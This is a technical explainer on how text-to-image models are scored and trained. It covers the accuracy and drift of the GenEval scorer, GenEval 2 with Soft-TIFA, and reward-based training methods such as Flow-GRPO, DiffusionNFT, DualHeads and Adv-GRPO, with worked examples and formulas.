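| Task | GenEval | CLIPScore | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Two objects | 80% | 83% | 87% |
| Counting | 82% | 73% | 90% |
| Colours | 81% | 83% | 85% |
| Position | 82% | 68% | 80% |
| Attribute binding | 80% | 73% | 85% |

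GenEval is ahead on the three tasks that need more than recognising what is in the picture, and slightly behind on the others. On position, it agrees with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Its figure for single objects is less impressive than it looks, because almost all of those images were correct and a scorer that passed everything would have done very well. GenEval's kappa on this task was about 0.

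The paper illustrates three kinds of error. If an object has holes, its outline may include the background that shows through them, and CLIP may then choose the wrong colour. If several objects of the same kind overlap, the detector may merge their boxes, which makes the count too low. Clip art and other simple drawings differ from the photographs in COCO, so the detector recognises objects in them less reliably.

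All three problems can cause the scorer to fail a correct image. The overall scores also suggest that the scorer was too strict from the beginning. GenEval scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 0.50 and IF-XL at 0.61, while people scored them at 0.57 and 0.72. The comparison is rough, because people saw images for only 100 of the 553 prompts per model.

### Drift from human judgment

Newer image models have made the problem worse. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, call it benchmark drift: the scorer stays the same while the images change, so its verdicts move away from those of people. They generated one image per GenEval prompt with each of eight models, and a second set from longer, rewritten prompts with six of them. Three people judged each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations. With the original prompts, the results were:

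| Generator | GenEval score | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The gap grows from about 2 points for the oldest model to 17.7 points for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues point out that papers often report gains of 2 or 3 points on this benchmark. The error also varies enough between models to change their ranking. GenEval places Gemini below both Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people place it first.

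The two human studies differ on the starting point. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, people were more generous than the scorer in 2023 and slightly less generous in 2025. A difference of this size is not surprising, because the studies used different images and questions. However, some of the gap for recent models may come from strictness the scorer already had in 2023 rather than from drift, especially as IF-XL had a gap of 11 points that year. Still, Kamath and colleagues used one procedure for all eight models, and the trend within their data is clear.

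They attribute this to the detector having learned what objects look like from COCO photographs, where dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table from another angle, the detector labelled it a bench with a confidence of 0.86, and the scorer recorded no dining table. Bagel also correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, presumably because COCO has birds in the sky and toothbrushes in bathrooms.

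Some errors come from the geometry of the bounding boxes, so a better detector would not fix them. A suitcase under a table usually sits inside the table's box, so the two boxes overlap heavily and a correct image will probably fail.

With rewritten prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of the images from each of the last four models in the table to be correct. This leaves little room for improvement, even though GenEval scored the same images at only 80–87%. Researchers still use the original scorer. For example, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval results with the official Mask2Former detector.

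### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues propose GenEval 2, a harder set of prompts, and a new scoring method. GenEval 2 has 800 template prompts with 40 kinds of object, half of them from outside COCO. It adds materials, patterns, and relations such as "behind" and "chasing", and its counts go up to seven. Each prompt has 3 to 10 elements, which the paper calls atoms. Each object, attribute, count or relation is one atom. People judged half of the benchmark. The best model got 85.3% of the atoms right, but only 35.8% of its images had every atom right.

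The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses a vision-language model instead of an object detector. The model answers one question per atom, and Soft-TIFA records the probability it assigns to the correct answer. The prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" produces seven questions. For one image generated by FLUX.1[dev], the vision-language model assigned probabilities of about 0.99 to five of the correct answers, including those about colour, material and position, but below one in ten million to each of the two correct counts.

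There are two ways to combine the seven values. The arithmetic mean is 0.71, which estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean is

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{7} p_i\right)^{1/7} \approx 0.01,$$

which is close to 0 because one very low value pulls down the whole product. It plays the role of GenEval's all-or-nothing verdict, but unlike that verdict it changes gradually as the individual probabilities change.

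Kamath and colleagues compared scoring methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean reached 94.5%. VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4% with the same vision-language model. TIFA, which uses separate questions but counts each answer as either right or wrong, reached 91.6%.

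The AUROC only measures how well a method ranks images, and Soft-TIFA's score overstates the share that are fully correct. It gives Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6 on whole prompts, while people found 31.0% of the images fully correct. This gap of 13.6 points is not much smaller than the 17.7-point gap, in the opposite direction, that discredited the old scorer. Part of the gap arises because Soft-TIFA gives some credit to an image with one doubtful atom, where a person would give none.

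The new method also underrates models on relations such as "chasing". It gave FLUX.1[dev], Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image an average of 31.4 on these, while people gave them 65.0.

Vision-language models can become outdated as well. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of them, released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore agreed less with human judgments on images from generators released after the vision-language model. The decline was smaller for Soft-TIFA, perhaps because simple questions about single atoms are easier to answer for unfamiliar images. They acknowledge that Soft-TIFA may drift similarly over a longer period.

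### The EPIC audit

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) also checked the original scorer. The paper presents a method that improves images without training by checking each one against a list of requirements, then editing it or generating a new one. With the generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B, the method scored 90.0% on GenEval. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to check whether the 227 images that GenEval failed really violated their prompts. GPT-5.5 rated 190 of them (84%) as correct.

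| Task | Images that GenEval failed | Correct according to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 |
| Colours | 41 | 29 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Single object | 3 | 3 |

Several of the examples resemble the failures from 2023. For "a green tennis racket and a black dog", GenEval classified the racket as brown. A racket is mostly holes, so the background between the strings may well have determined the colour. In other cases, the detector missed one of three apples or found no baseball bat.

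EPIC's true score would be about 98% instead of 90% if GPT-5.5 was right every time and every image that GenEval passed was correct, but neither assumption is safe. No human checked GPT-5.5's verdicts, which may have been too lenient. The audit also covered only failed images, so it could find correct images that GenEval had rejected but not incorrect ones that it had accepted, and the corrected score could only go up. Mun and colleagues note that the 84% is not the rate at which GenEval rejects correct images. Calculating that rate would also require knowing how many of the passed images were correct.

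### Interpreting a score of 95%

Flow-GRPO's headline result on this benchmark is 95%. What this implies about the images depends on two error rates. Let $p$ be the share of images that are really correct, $s$ the share of correct images that pass, and $f$ the share of incorrect images that pass. The expected score is then

$$\text{score} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f .$$

Very different combinations produce the same 95%:

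| Correct images that pass ($s$) | Incorrect images that pass ($f$) | Images that are really correct ($p$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 96% | 0% | 99% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 98% | 80% | 83% |

The human study of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gives a rough estimate of $s$ for a strong generator that was probably not trained on this reward. People accepted 93.1% of its images, and GenEval accepted 75.4%. Even if every image GenEval accepted was correct, it rejected about 19% of the correct ones. A generator that made only correct images of the same kind would therefore score about 81%.

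Images like Gemini's thus can't score 95%, however accurate they are. To reach that score, a generator has to produce images that the scorer handles better, for example with well-separated objects seen from angles that are common in COCO. Training on the reward encourages this. When the detector mistakes a correctly drawn toothbrush for a bird, the image gets a low reward, and GRPO makes similar images less likely. The effect may be harmless, since users usually want a clearly visible toothbrush, but it can also narrow the range of views and styles.

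A model can also reach such a score without further training. Mun and colleagues had FLUX.2-Klein-9B generate 32 images per prompt and kept the one that a separate model, NVILA, rated highest. This raised the GenEval score from 85.0% to 96.4%. The GenEval scorer therefore has no fixed ceiling near 81%, and its error rates depend on which images it receives.

The value of $f$ is harder to estimate, because the differences between GenEval and human scores are net figures, in which wrongly passed images cancel out wrongly failed ones. Training probably also raises $f$. It removes mistakes that lower the reward but not those the scorer misses, so the scorer should miss a growing share of the mistakes that remain. The third and fourth rows of the table are therefore more plausible for a trained generator than for an untrained one.

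These problems make it unreliable to compare models trained on the reward with other models. Liu and colleagues point out that their trained SD3.5-M scores 95%, above GPT-4o's 84%. By the same measure it would beat Gemini 2.5 Flash Image by 20 points, but people judged 93% of Gemini's images correct, so the real lead could be at most about 7 points. Comparing the trained SD3.5-M with the same model before this training, which scored 63%, is safer because the gain is much larger than the scorer's known errors. To find out how many of the trained model's images are really correct, people would have to check a sample of those that passed as well as those that failed.

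## Training without a gradient from the reward

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. Software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves it. This calculation can't be carried through rewards like OCR accuracy and GenEval, so researchers generate many images, compare their scores, and estimate a gradient from the differences.

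### Where the derivative disappears

Both rewards start with differentiable neural networks, so making a pixel slightly brighter slightly changes the OCR network's probabilities and the object detector's confidences. The derivative disappears in the steps that follow.

Suppose the "a" on the "Fresh Bread" sign is badly shaped, and the OCR network gives it a probability of 0.50 of being an "e" and 0.40 of being an "a". The program outputs the most likely character, "e". With one error in ten characters, the released Flow-GRPO code gives a reward of 0.90. If a small change in the image raises the probability of "a" to 0.41, the program still outputs "e" and the reward stays at 0.90. The reward jumps to 1 only when "a" becomes more likely than "e". The reward is therefore a piecewise constant function of the image, so its derivative is 0 almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps.

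Several steps in the two rewards have this effect:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the likeliest character | Probabilities | One character |
| Computing the edit distance | Two strings | A whole number |
| Keeping detections above 0.3 or 0.9 | Confidences | Each object kept or dropped |
| Counting the objects | The kept detections | A whole number |
| Choosing the closest of ten colours | Similarities from CLIP | One colour |
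| Checking that a dog is right of a teddy bear | Positions and widths of boxes | Yes or no |

Graded credit doesn't solve this problem. Flow-GRPO's counting reward has more levels than GenEval's binary verdict, but it is still flat between the jumps.

### Backpropagating through a reward

If the reward is differentiable, as PickScore is, the chain rule connects it to the generator's parameters $\theta$:

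$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0, c) = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}.$$

The factor $\partial r/\partial x_0$ measures how the reward changes with each colour value in the image, and $\partial x_0/\partial\theta$ measures how the image changes with each parameter. For a rule, $\partial r/\partial x_0$ is 0 wherever it exists, so the product of the two factors, which is the gradient of the reward with respect to the parameters, is 0 however bad the image is.

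Two methods from 2023, AlignProp and DRaFT (from the paper with the rewritten JPEG algorithm), train generators in this direct way. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, call the approach highly effective but limited, even with a differentiable reward. The generator produces an image through a long chain of denoising steps, and backpropagating through the whole chain takes a lot of memory and can make the gradient explode. They say that in practice the approach can only tune the steps at low noise levels, near the end of the chain.

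### A gradient from scores alone

Reinforcement learning avoids differentiating the reward. Let $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ be the probability density with which the generator produces image $x$ for prompt $c$. For one prompt, the average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \int p_\theta(x \mid c)\, r(x, c)\, dx .$$

Changing $\theta$ changes how likely each image is, but it doesn't change the reward for a given image. The gradient therefore only acts on $p_\theta$. Since $\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$,

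$$\nabla_\theta J = \int r(x,c)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x \mid c)\, dx = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(x, c)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid c) \,\big].$$

To estimate the policy gradient, one generates images, computes for each the direction in parameter space that would make it more likely, multiplies that direction by the image's reward, and averages the results. The estimate uses only the reward's value, so the reward does not need to be differentiable.

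The average reward can have a slope even when the reward itself has none. Suppose a generator outputs a single number $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1, and the reward is 1 if $x$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The reward is flat on both sides of 0, but the average reward is the probability that $x$ is above 0, which rises smoothly with $\theta$. At $\theta = -1$ it is 0.159, with a slope of 0.242. For this generator $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = x - \theta$, so the formula multiplies each sample's reward by this difference. The expected value of that product at $\theta = -1$ is also 0.242.

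The estimate is noisy, though, with a single-sample standard deviation of 0.58, more than twice the slope. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the slope takes about 580 samples. Subtracting a constant from every reward can reduce the noise. It doesn't change the expected gradient, because $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ averages to 0. If the constant is the average reward of 0.159, about 410 samples are enough. The formula in Nahim and colleagues' survey accordingly uses an advantage instead of the reward, which is how much better a sample is than the usual result.

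### How Flow-GRPO applies the formula

The policy gradient requires the probability of an image, which is hard to compute for a flow-matching model because the model defines it only through the path from noise to image. Flow-GRPO therefore follows DDPO in treating each denoising step as a separate decision. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum of terms that are easy to compute.

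Training repeats four operations:

1. The generator produces a group of 24 images for one prompt, each in ten denoising steps, and the software stores the intermediate states.
2. The scorer gives each finished image a reward $R_i$.
3. The software converts the rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)} .$$

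4. An update to the parameters makes the steps behind images with positive advantages more likely and those behind images with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule limits how far the update goes, and a KL penalty keeps the generator close to the original model.

Consider a group of just four images for the bakery prompt:

| Text that the OCR program outputs | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
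| Fresh Bread | 1 | +1.41 |
| Fersh Bread | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fresh Braed | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fersh Braed | 0.6 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.141. The update moves the model toward the correct sign and away from the one with two misspelled words. The two signs with one misspelled word each score exactly the mean, so they have no effect on the update, even though both are wrong.

If all four signs had said "Fresh Braed", every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be 0, so the generator would learn nothing about spelling from the group. The same would be true if all four signs were spelled correctly. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing 0 by 0 in these cases.

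Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the overall size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.97 produce advantages of about +0.58 for the first three images and −1.73 for the last, and so do rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. One wrong letter in a long phrase can therefore count as much as a sign with no readable text, and so can a correct letter that the OCR program misread.

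### Clipping and the KL penalty

Generating images is expensive, so it helps to make more than one update from the same group. After the first update, however, the generator is no longer quite the one that produced the images. The objective accounts for this with the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-\Delta t} \mid x_t, c)},$$

where $x_t$ is the partly denoised image at time $t$, $x_{t-\Delta t}$ is the next one, and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the parameters that generated the group. For each step of each image, training maximises

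$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}} .$$

At the first update $\rho = 1$, and the gradient of $\rho A$ is the policy gradient with the advantage in place of the reward. Later updates raise $\rho$ for steps with a positive advantage. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the clipped term is constant once $\rho$ passes 1.2, and these steps no longer push the parameters. Without this limit, a few images that scored well by chance could change the parameters too much. If the advantage is negative and updates from other images have raised $\rho$ to 1.3, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the objective still pushes the probability back down.

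The KL penalty measures how much the trained generator's steps differ from the original model's. In Flow-GRPO it reduces to a multiple of $\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$, the squared difference between the directions that the two networks predict. Unlike the reward, it is differentiable, so training backpropagates through it. Liu and colleagues set its weight $\beta$ to 0.04 for GenEval and OCR accuracy and to 0.01 for PickScore. The penalty depends only on the size of a change, so correcting the spelling incurs the same penalty as an equally large change that ruins the background, but only the correction raises the reward.

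### Why the sampler has to be random

An ordinary flow-matching sampler computes each step as $x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - v\,\Delta t$, so the current image completely determines the next one. This makes the probabilities in $\rho$ impractical to compute. It also means that samples in a group differ only in their starting noise, which reduces exploration.

Liu and colleagues therefore add randomness to every step:

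$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - v\,\Delta t - \frac{\sigma_t^2 \Delta t}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1 + \sigma_t \sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v .$$

Here $\hat{x}_1$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the image, $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise, and $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ sets the strength of the fresh noise. The step removes some extra estimated noise and replaces it with fresh noise. Liu and colleagues prove that, with infinitely small steps, the images at every $t$ have the same distribution as under the deterministic sampler, even though they are now reached by random paths.

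Each step now follows a normal distribution around a mean $\mu_\theta$, and its log-probability is

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-\Delta t} - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2 \Delta t} + \text{constant}.$$

The update moves $\mu_\theta$ towards the point the sampler reached if the image has a positive advantage, and away from it if the advantage is negative. Over many groups, this shifts the generator towards the random deviations that tended to improve the spelling.

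In tests on the OCR reward with the noise level set to $a = 0.1$, the model explored too little and the reward rose slowly. Raising $a$ to 0.7 made training faster, but going from 0.7 to 1.0 brought no further gain. With still more noise, the images deteriorated until every reward was 0 and training failed.

With a realistic number of steps, the random sampler is only an approximation. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, show that each step leaves more noise in the image than the schedule allows for. With ten equal steps and $a = 0.7$, the step from $t = 0.5$ to $t = 0.4$ should leave a noise level of 0.40 but leaves about 0.415. The excess builds up, and the reward model ends up scoring grainy images. Wang and Yu replace the update with

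$$x_{t-\Delta t} = (1-s)\,\hat{x}_0 + s\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\right)\hat{x}_1 + s\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\right)\epsilon, \qquad s = t - \Delta t,$$

where $\hat{x}_0$ is the network's estimate of the finished image and $\eta$ sets the randomness. The squares of the sine and cosine add up to 1, so the noise level is exactly $s$ whatever the value of $\eta$. In their experiments, this made training faster for all the rewards they tried. It raised the final score for aesthetic and preference rewards, but not noticeably for detection-based ones. That makes sense if grain spoils the look of a picture more than it hides the objects in it.

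To speed up training, Liu and colleagues generate images in ten steps instead of the usual 40, which causes colour drift and blurs fine detail. Training became more than four times as fast and reached the same final reward. Cutting the number to five brought no consistent further gain. These rough images are good enough for training because GRPO only compares images within a group, and all of them are rough in the same way. After training, the generator goes back to 40 deterministic steps. The paper's scores come from images made this way, so what the generator learned on rough images carries over to clean ones.

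### The price in samples

A 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 colour values. Backpropagation through PickScore gives a derivative for each of them, while GRPO uses a single number, the advantage, for the whole image and applies it equally to all ten denoising steps and every part of the picture. The advantage therefore doesn't identify which letter of a misspelled sign is wrong, and when a correctly spelled sign hangs under an ugly sky, the update makes both more likely. These accidental associations cancel out only over many images.

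Zheng and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 training steps on GenEval, and Liu and colleagues used 24 A800 GPUs. In *OP-GRPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) say that training of this kind often takes thousands of GPU hours, and give two reasons. First, GRPO discards every image after one round of updates, even the good ones. Second, if a prompt is so hard that nearly all images score 0, the advantages and the gradient both vanish.

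The method keeps successful samples in a buffer, which stores at most one path from noise to image per prompt and favours high rewards and recent samples. When a prompt with a stored path comes up again, that path replaces one new image in the group. This alone saves little generation, but it could give the model one good example to learn from when the new images all fail.

An older version of the generator produced the stored path, and putting that version's probabilities into the ratio $\rho$ caused clipping to discard more than 40% of the stored samples. Zhang and colleagues leave $\rho$ unchanged and multiply the whole term by a separate correction factor, which is the probability of the path under the current generator divided by its probability under the older one. Clipping then discarded only 11.8%. They also leave out the last few steps of a stored path, where the noise is close to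 0 and a tiny difference between the two versions greatly changes the probability. On average, the method reached Flow-GRPO's final performance in 34.2% of the training steps.

### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT, by Zheng and colleagues, trains with the ordinary flow-matching loss, whose target is the direction $v = x_1 - x_0$, and does not use step probabilities. The generator produces the training images, and the reward determines whether training moves the network towards or away from each one.

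The method first generates a group of images for a prompt and converts each reward $R$ into a number $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{Z},\, -1,\, 1\right),$$

where $Z$ is a scaling factor. One can think of $q$ as the probability of sorting the image into a "good" pile instead of a "bad" one. The method then mixes each image with noise and minimises

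$$q\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-q)\,\|v^- - v\|^2,$$

$$v^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\, v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\, v_\theta .$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the network that generated the images, $v_\theta$ is the prediction of the network being trained, and $\beta$ is a setting unrelated to the KL weight. With $\beta = 1$, $v^+$ is the new prediction and $v^-$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old one. Moving $v^-$ towards a bad image therefore moves the new prediction away from that image.

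Solving for the minimum makes this clearer. For a single noised image, the best prediction is

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2q-1}{\beta}\,(v - v_{\text{old}}).$$

With $Z = 0.4$ and $\beta = 1$, the earlier rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 give $q$ values of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The target for the best image lies halfway between the old prediction and the direction that leads to that image. For the two average images, the target is the old prediction. For the worst image, it lies the same distance from the old prediction in the opposite direction.

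The reward is again only a weight, so it doesn't have to be differentiable. DiffusionNFT also doesn't need a random sampler or a record of the intermediate states, so it can train on clean images from whichever sampler works best. Zheng and colleagues found it to be 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, depending on the task.

Without the term for bad images, the reward collapsed almost immediately, although language models often learn well from good samples alone. When each new version of the network immediately took over image generation, the model improved quickly at first and then collapsed. Zheng and colleagues therefore update the generating network gradually toward the trained one, and more slowly as training goes on.

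DiffusionNFT still has the basic limitation of a single score per image. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every $q$ is 0.5 and the target is the old prediction.

### DualHeads

In the *DualHeads* paper (October 2026), the generator instead follows a gradient from a learned network. Zhu and colleagues designed the method for generators that need only a few steps, four in their main experiments. Developers make these generators by distillation, which trains a fast model to reproduce a slow model's results. Policy gradients become very noisy with so few steps, and methods such as DiffusionNFT rely on a predicted direction that a distilled model may not preserve.

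DualHeads adds two small networks, called heads, to a frozen diffusion model that extracts features from noised images. The *reward head* learns to predict which images score well. Its training labels are

$$y = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{A}{C},\, -1,\, 1\right), \qquad C = 2.5,$$

where $A$ is the same advantage as in GRPO. The four bakery signs would get labels of 0.78, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.22. The *reference head* is a discriminator that learns to tell reference images from generated ones.

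In each round, the generator produces 24 images for each of 48 prompts, and the OCR program or GenEval scores all 1,152 of them. Both heads train on the results. The software then freezes the heads and updates the generator to raise

$$\lambda_D D + \lambda_R R,$$

where $D$ and $R$ are the outputs of the reference head and the reward head. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_R$ were 1 and 10 for OCR accuracy and 1 and 50 for GenEval. The gradient passes through the heads and a single generator step, which avoids the long chain that makes direct backpropagation difficult.

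The reward head has a useful slope even though the rule it learns from has none. It takes noised images as input, and many finished images could have produced the same noised one. Its ideal output, expressed as a probability, is the average label of all those finished images. A slight change to the noised image changes how likely each of them is, so the average changes gradually. In the one-number example, the spread of $x$ turned a jump into a slope in the same way.

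The reference head replaces the KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues show that, if this head is optimal, the objective is the average output of the reward head minus a KL penalty for departing from the reference images. The ratio $\lambda_D/\lambda_R$ sets the strength of the penalty. For OCR accuracy, the original SD3.5-M generated eight candidate reference images for each of 5,000 prompts, and the researchers kept each prompt's highest-reward candidate if its reward was at least 0.6.

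The generator follows the reward head, so a poorly trained head misleads it. Zhu and colleagues normally train the head for 1,000 steps before the generator starts to learn. When they skipped this, OCR accuracy was nearly 0.5 lower at the first checkpoint, but the run caught up after about 8 of its 20 hours. Even a well-trained head reproduces the rule's flaws, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the reference head cannot detect when the generator is exploiting the reward.

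### Backpropagating through the recogniser

Mao and colleagues are right that OCR accuracy is non-differentiable if they mean the finished score, but the OCR network can still supply a gradient. Researchers can compute a loss, a quantity that training lowers, from the network's probabilities or internal features before the program chooses its characters. They have done this for years, mostly in addition to ordinary training on real images.

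Some of these losses compare features. *OCR-VQGAN* (2022) passes an image and its reconstruction through a frozen text detector and penalises the squared difference between the detector's intermediate features. *AnyText* (2023) applies a similar idea to a diffusion model. During training, it estimates the finished image from a noised one, crops the region with text, and passes it and the same region of the original image through an OCR model. Its "text perceptual loss" is the squared error between the two sets of features. The loss has a low weight at high noise levels, where the estimate is too blurred to contain legible text. *TextPixs* (2025) uses a clean rendering of the requested text for the comparison instead of the original image.

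Other losses use character probabilities. *Scene Style Text Editing* (2023) uses cross-entropy, which for each character is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the recogniser's probability for the correct character. For the badly shaped "a" on the bakery sign, $p = 0.40$ and the loss is 0.92. If $p$ rises to 0.41, the loss falls to 0.89, but the OCR reward stays the same because the program still outputs "e". The gradient of the loss also gives a direction for further improvement.

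Cross-entropy requires the recogniser's outputs to line up with the letters. *Empowering Backbone Models for Visual Text Generation with Input Granularity Control* (2024) uses a loss called CTC, which doesn't require this. Many recognisers scan a line of text in narrow slices and give probabilities for what each slice contains. Several sequences of slices can spell the same word, since a wide letter may fill two slices and a gap may fill one. CTC adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that spell the target and takes the negative logarithm of the sum.

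Even the edit distance can be made smooth. The standard algorithm repeatedly chooses the cheapest of three operations, namely an insertion, a deletion or a substitution. *TextPixs* gives a differentiable replacement for the minimum of three numbers:

$$\text{softmin}(a,b,c) = -\gamma \log\left(e^{-a/\gamma} + e^{-b/\gamma} + e^{-c/\gamma}\right).$$

For costs of 1, 2 and 2 and $\gamma = 0.5$, this gives 0.88 instead of 1, and the result changes smoothly with all three costs. If the substitution cost also depends on the recogniser's probabilities instead of being 0 or 1, the whole distance has a useful derivative.

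These methods are easiest to apply when the position of the text is known, as in training on real images with marked text. For a free prompt such as the bakery sign, a program must first find the text and decide what order to read it in, and both steps involve discrete choices. A gradient can still improve the letters inside the box the program chose, but it can't easily show that the box was the wrong one.

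### What the recogniser's gradient optimises

A surrogate loss can rank images differently from the rule it stands in for. Compare two signs with ten letters each:

| Sign | Probability of the right letter | OCR reward | Total cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten letters recognised, none of them clearly | 0.60 for each | 1 | 5.1 |
| Nine clear letters and one misread | 0.99 for nine, 0.40 for one | 0.9 | 1.0 |

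The rule gives the correctly spelled sign a better score, but cross-entropy, which measures how confidently the network recognises the letters, gives the misspelled one a much better score. Cross-entropy also keeps rewarding greater confidence after the spelling is right. Unlike the rule, a loss on features may count legible decorative lettering as an error if it compares the image with a clean rendering.

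An object count is harder to smooth. One could sum the detector's confidences instead of counting those above a threshold, so that three clear giraffes add up to about 3. But ten vague shapes with a confidence of 0.3 each would also add up to 3, and a gradient could lead the generator to either result.

Using the gradient also risks changing the image in ways that only the recogniser registers. The gradient shows which change to each colour value would most increase the probability of the right letter, but those changes need not form a stroke. A crop of 320 by 48 pixels has 46,080 colour values. Suppose that changing one value over its full range would change the log-odds of "a" by only 0.01 on average. Shifting every value by 1/255 of its range in the most favourable direction would then raise the log-odds by about 1.8, which multiplies the odds of "a" by six, though a person would see no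 difference. Researchers call images with such changes adversarial examples.

A text-to-image model can't set each pixel freely, because the same parameters have to work for every prompt. In the methods above, the ordinary training loss also keeps the output close to real images. There is better evidence for the milder form of the problem. *CharGen* (2024) points out that a loss based on an OCR network's features can overlook missing or extra strokes, as the OCR reward does. *CharGen* replaces the OCR network with one trained to restore letter shapes.

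GRPO is less vulnerable to invisible patterns of this kind because it doesn't calculate which pixels to change. A pattern has to appear by chance in a generated image before the reward can reinforce it, and a precise combination of tens of thousands of tiny changes is very unlikely to appear that way. The exploits that have emerged in reinforcement learning are coarser and easier to see, such as the number written above the turtles or the many small copies of one letter.

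## Why a fixed rule cannot serve as a discriminator

If a reward stays the same throughout training, the generator can exploit any error in it until the run ends. Adv-GRPO therefore changes the reward model when the generator seems to be exploiting it. Mao and colleagues do this with PickScore but not with OCR accuracy or GenEval, which they call "inherently deterministic and non-differentiable" and so unsuitable for adversarial training. Their conclusion is right, but those two properties don't fully explain it. A discriminator needs parameters that training can adjust until it separates reference images from generated ones, and the formula in a rule has almost none. Adjusting a rule this way would also stop it from measuring what it was built to measure.

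### The adversarial step in Adv-GRPO

Mao and colleagues noticed that existing reward models give low scores to many high-quality images. A generator that maximises such a reward may move away from good images, so they use good images to correct the reward model. The generator is Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), and Qwen-Image supplies eight reference images for each prompt. Training with PickScore works as follows:

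1. SD3 generates a group of 16 images for a prompt, PickScore scores them, and GRPO updates the generator.
2. The software compares the average score of the generated images with that of the reference images. While the reference images score higher, PickScore stays unchanged.
3. If the generated images score higher, Mao and colleagues treat this as a sign of reward hacking. The software then updates PickScore, with the reference images as positive examples and the generated images as negative ones.
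4. GRPO continues with the updated PickScore.

The update in the third step lowers the loss

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big[\log R_\phi(x_r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x_g}\big[\log\big(1 - R_\phi(x_g)\big)\big],$$

where $x_r$ is a reference image, $x_g$ is a generated image, and $R_\phi$ is the reward model's score on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the discriminator's objective from Goodfellow and colleagues with the sign reversed. The parameters $\phi$ are the last two layers of the part of PickScore that processes the image. Their learning rate is 60 times smaller than the generator's, so PickScore changes slowly and probably keeps much of what it learned from human choices.

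A second version of Adv-GRPO replaces PickScore with DINO, a general-purpose image-recognition network. DINO stays frozen, and a small classification head on top of it learns to tell reference images from generated ones. The head scores the whole image and a random selection of patches, and the reward combines the two scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The head gets ten updates for every generator update.

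### Determinism and differentiability

A reward is deterministic if it always gives the same image the same score. PickScore does this while its weights are fixed, as they are between updates in Adv-GRPO. Mao and colleagues' own method therefore trains a deterministic reward model adversarially.

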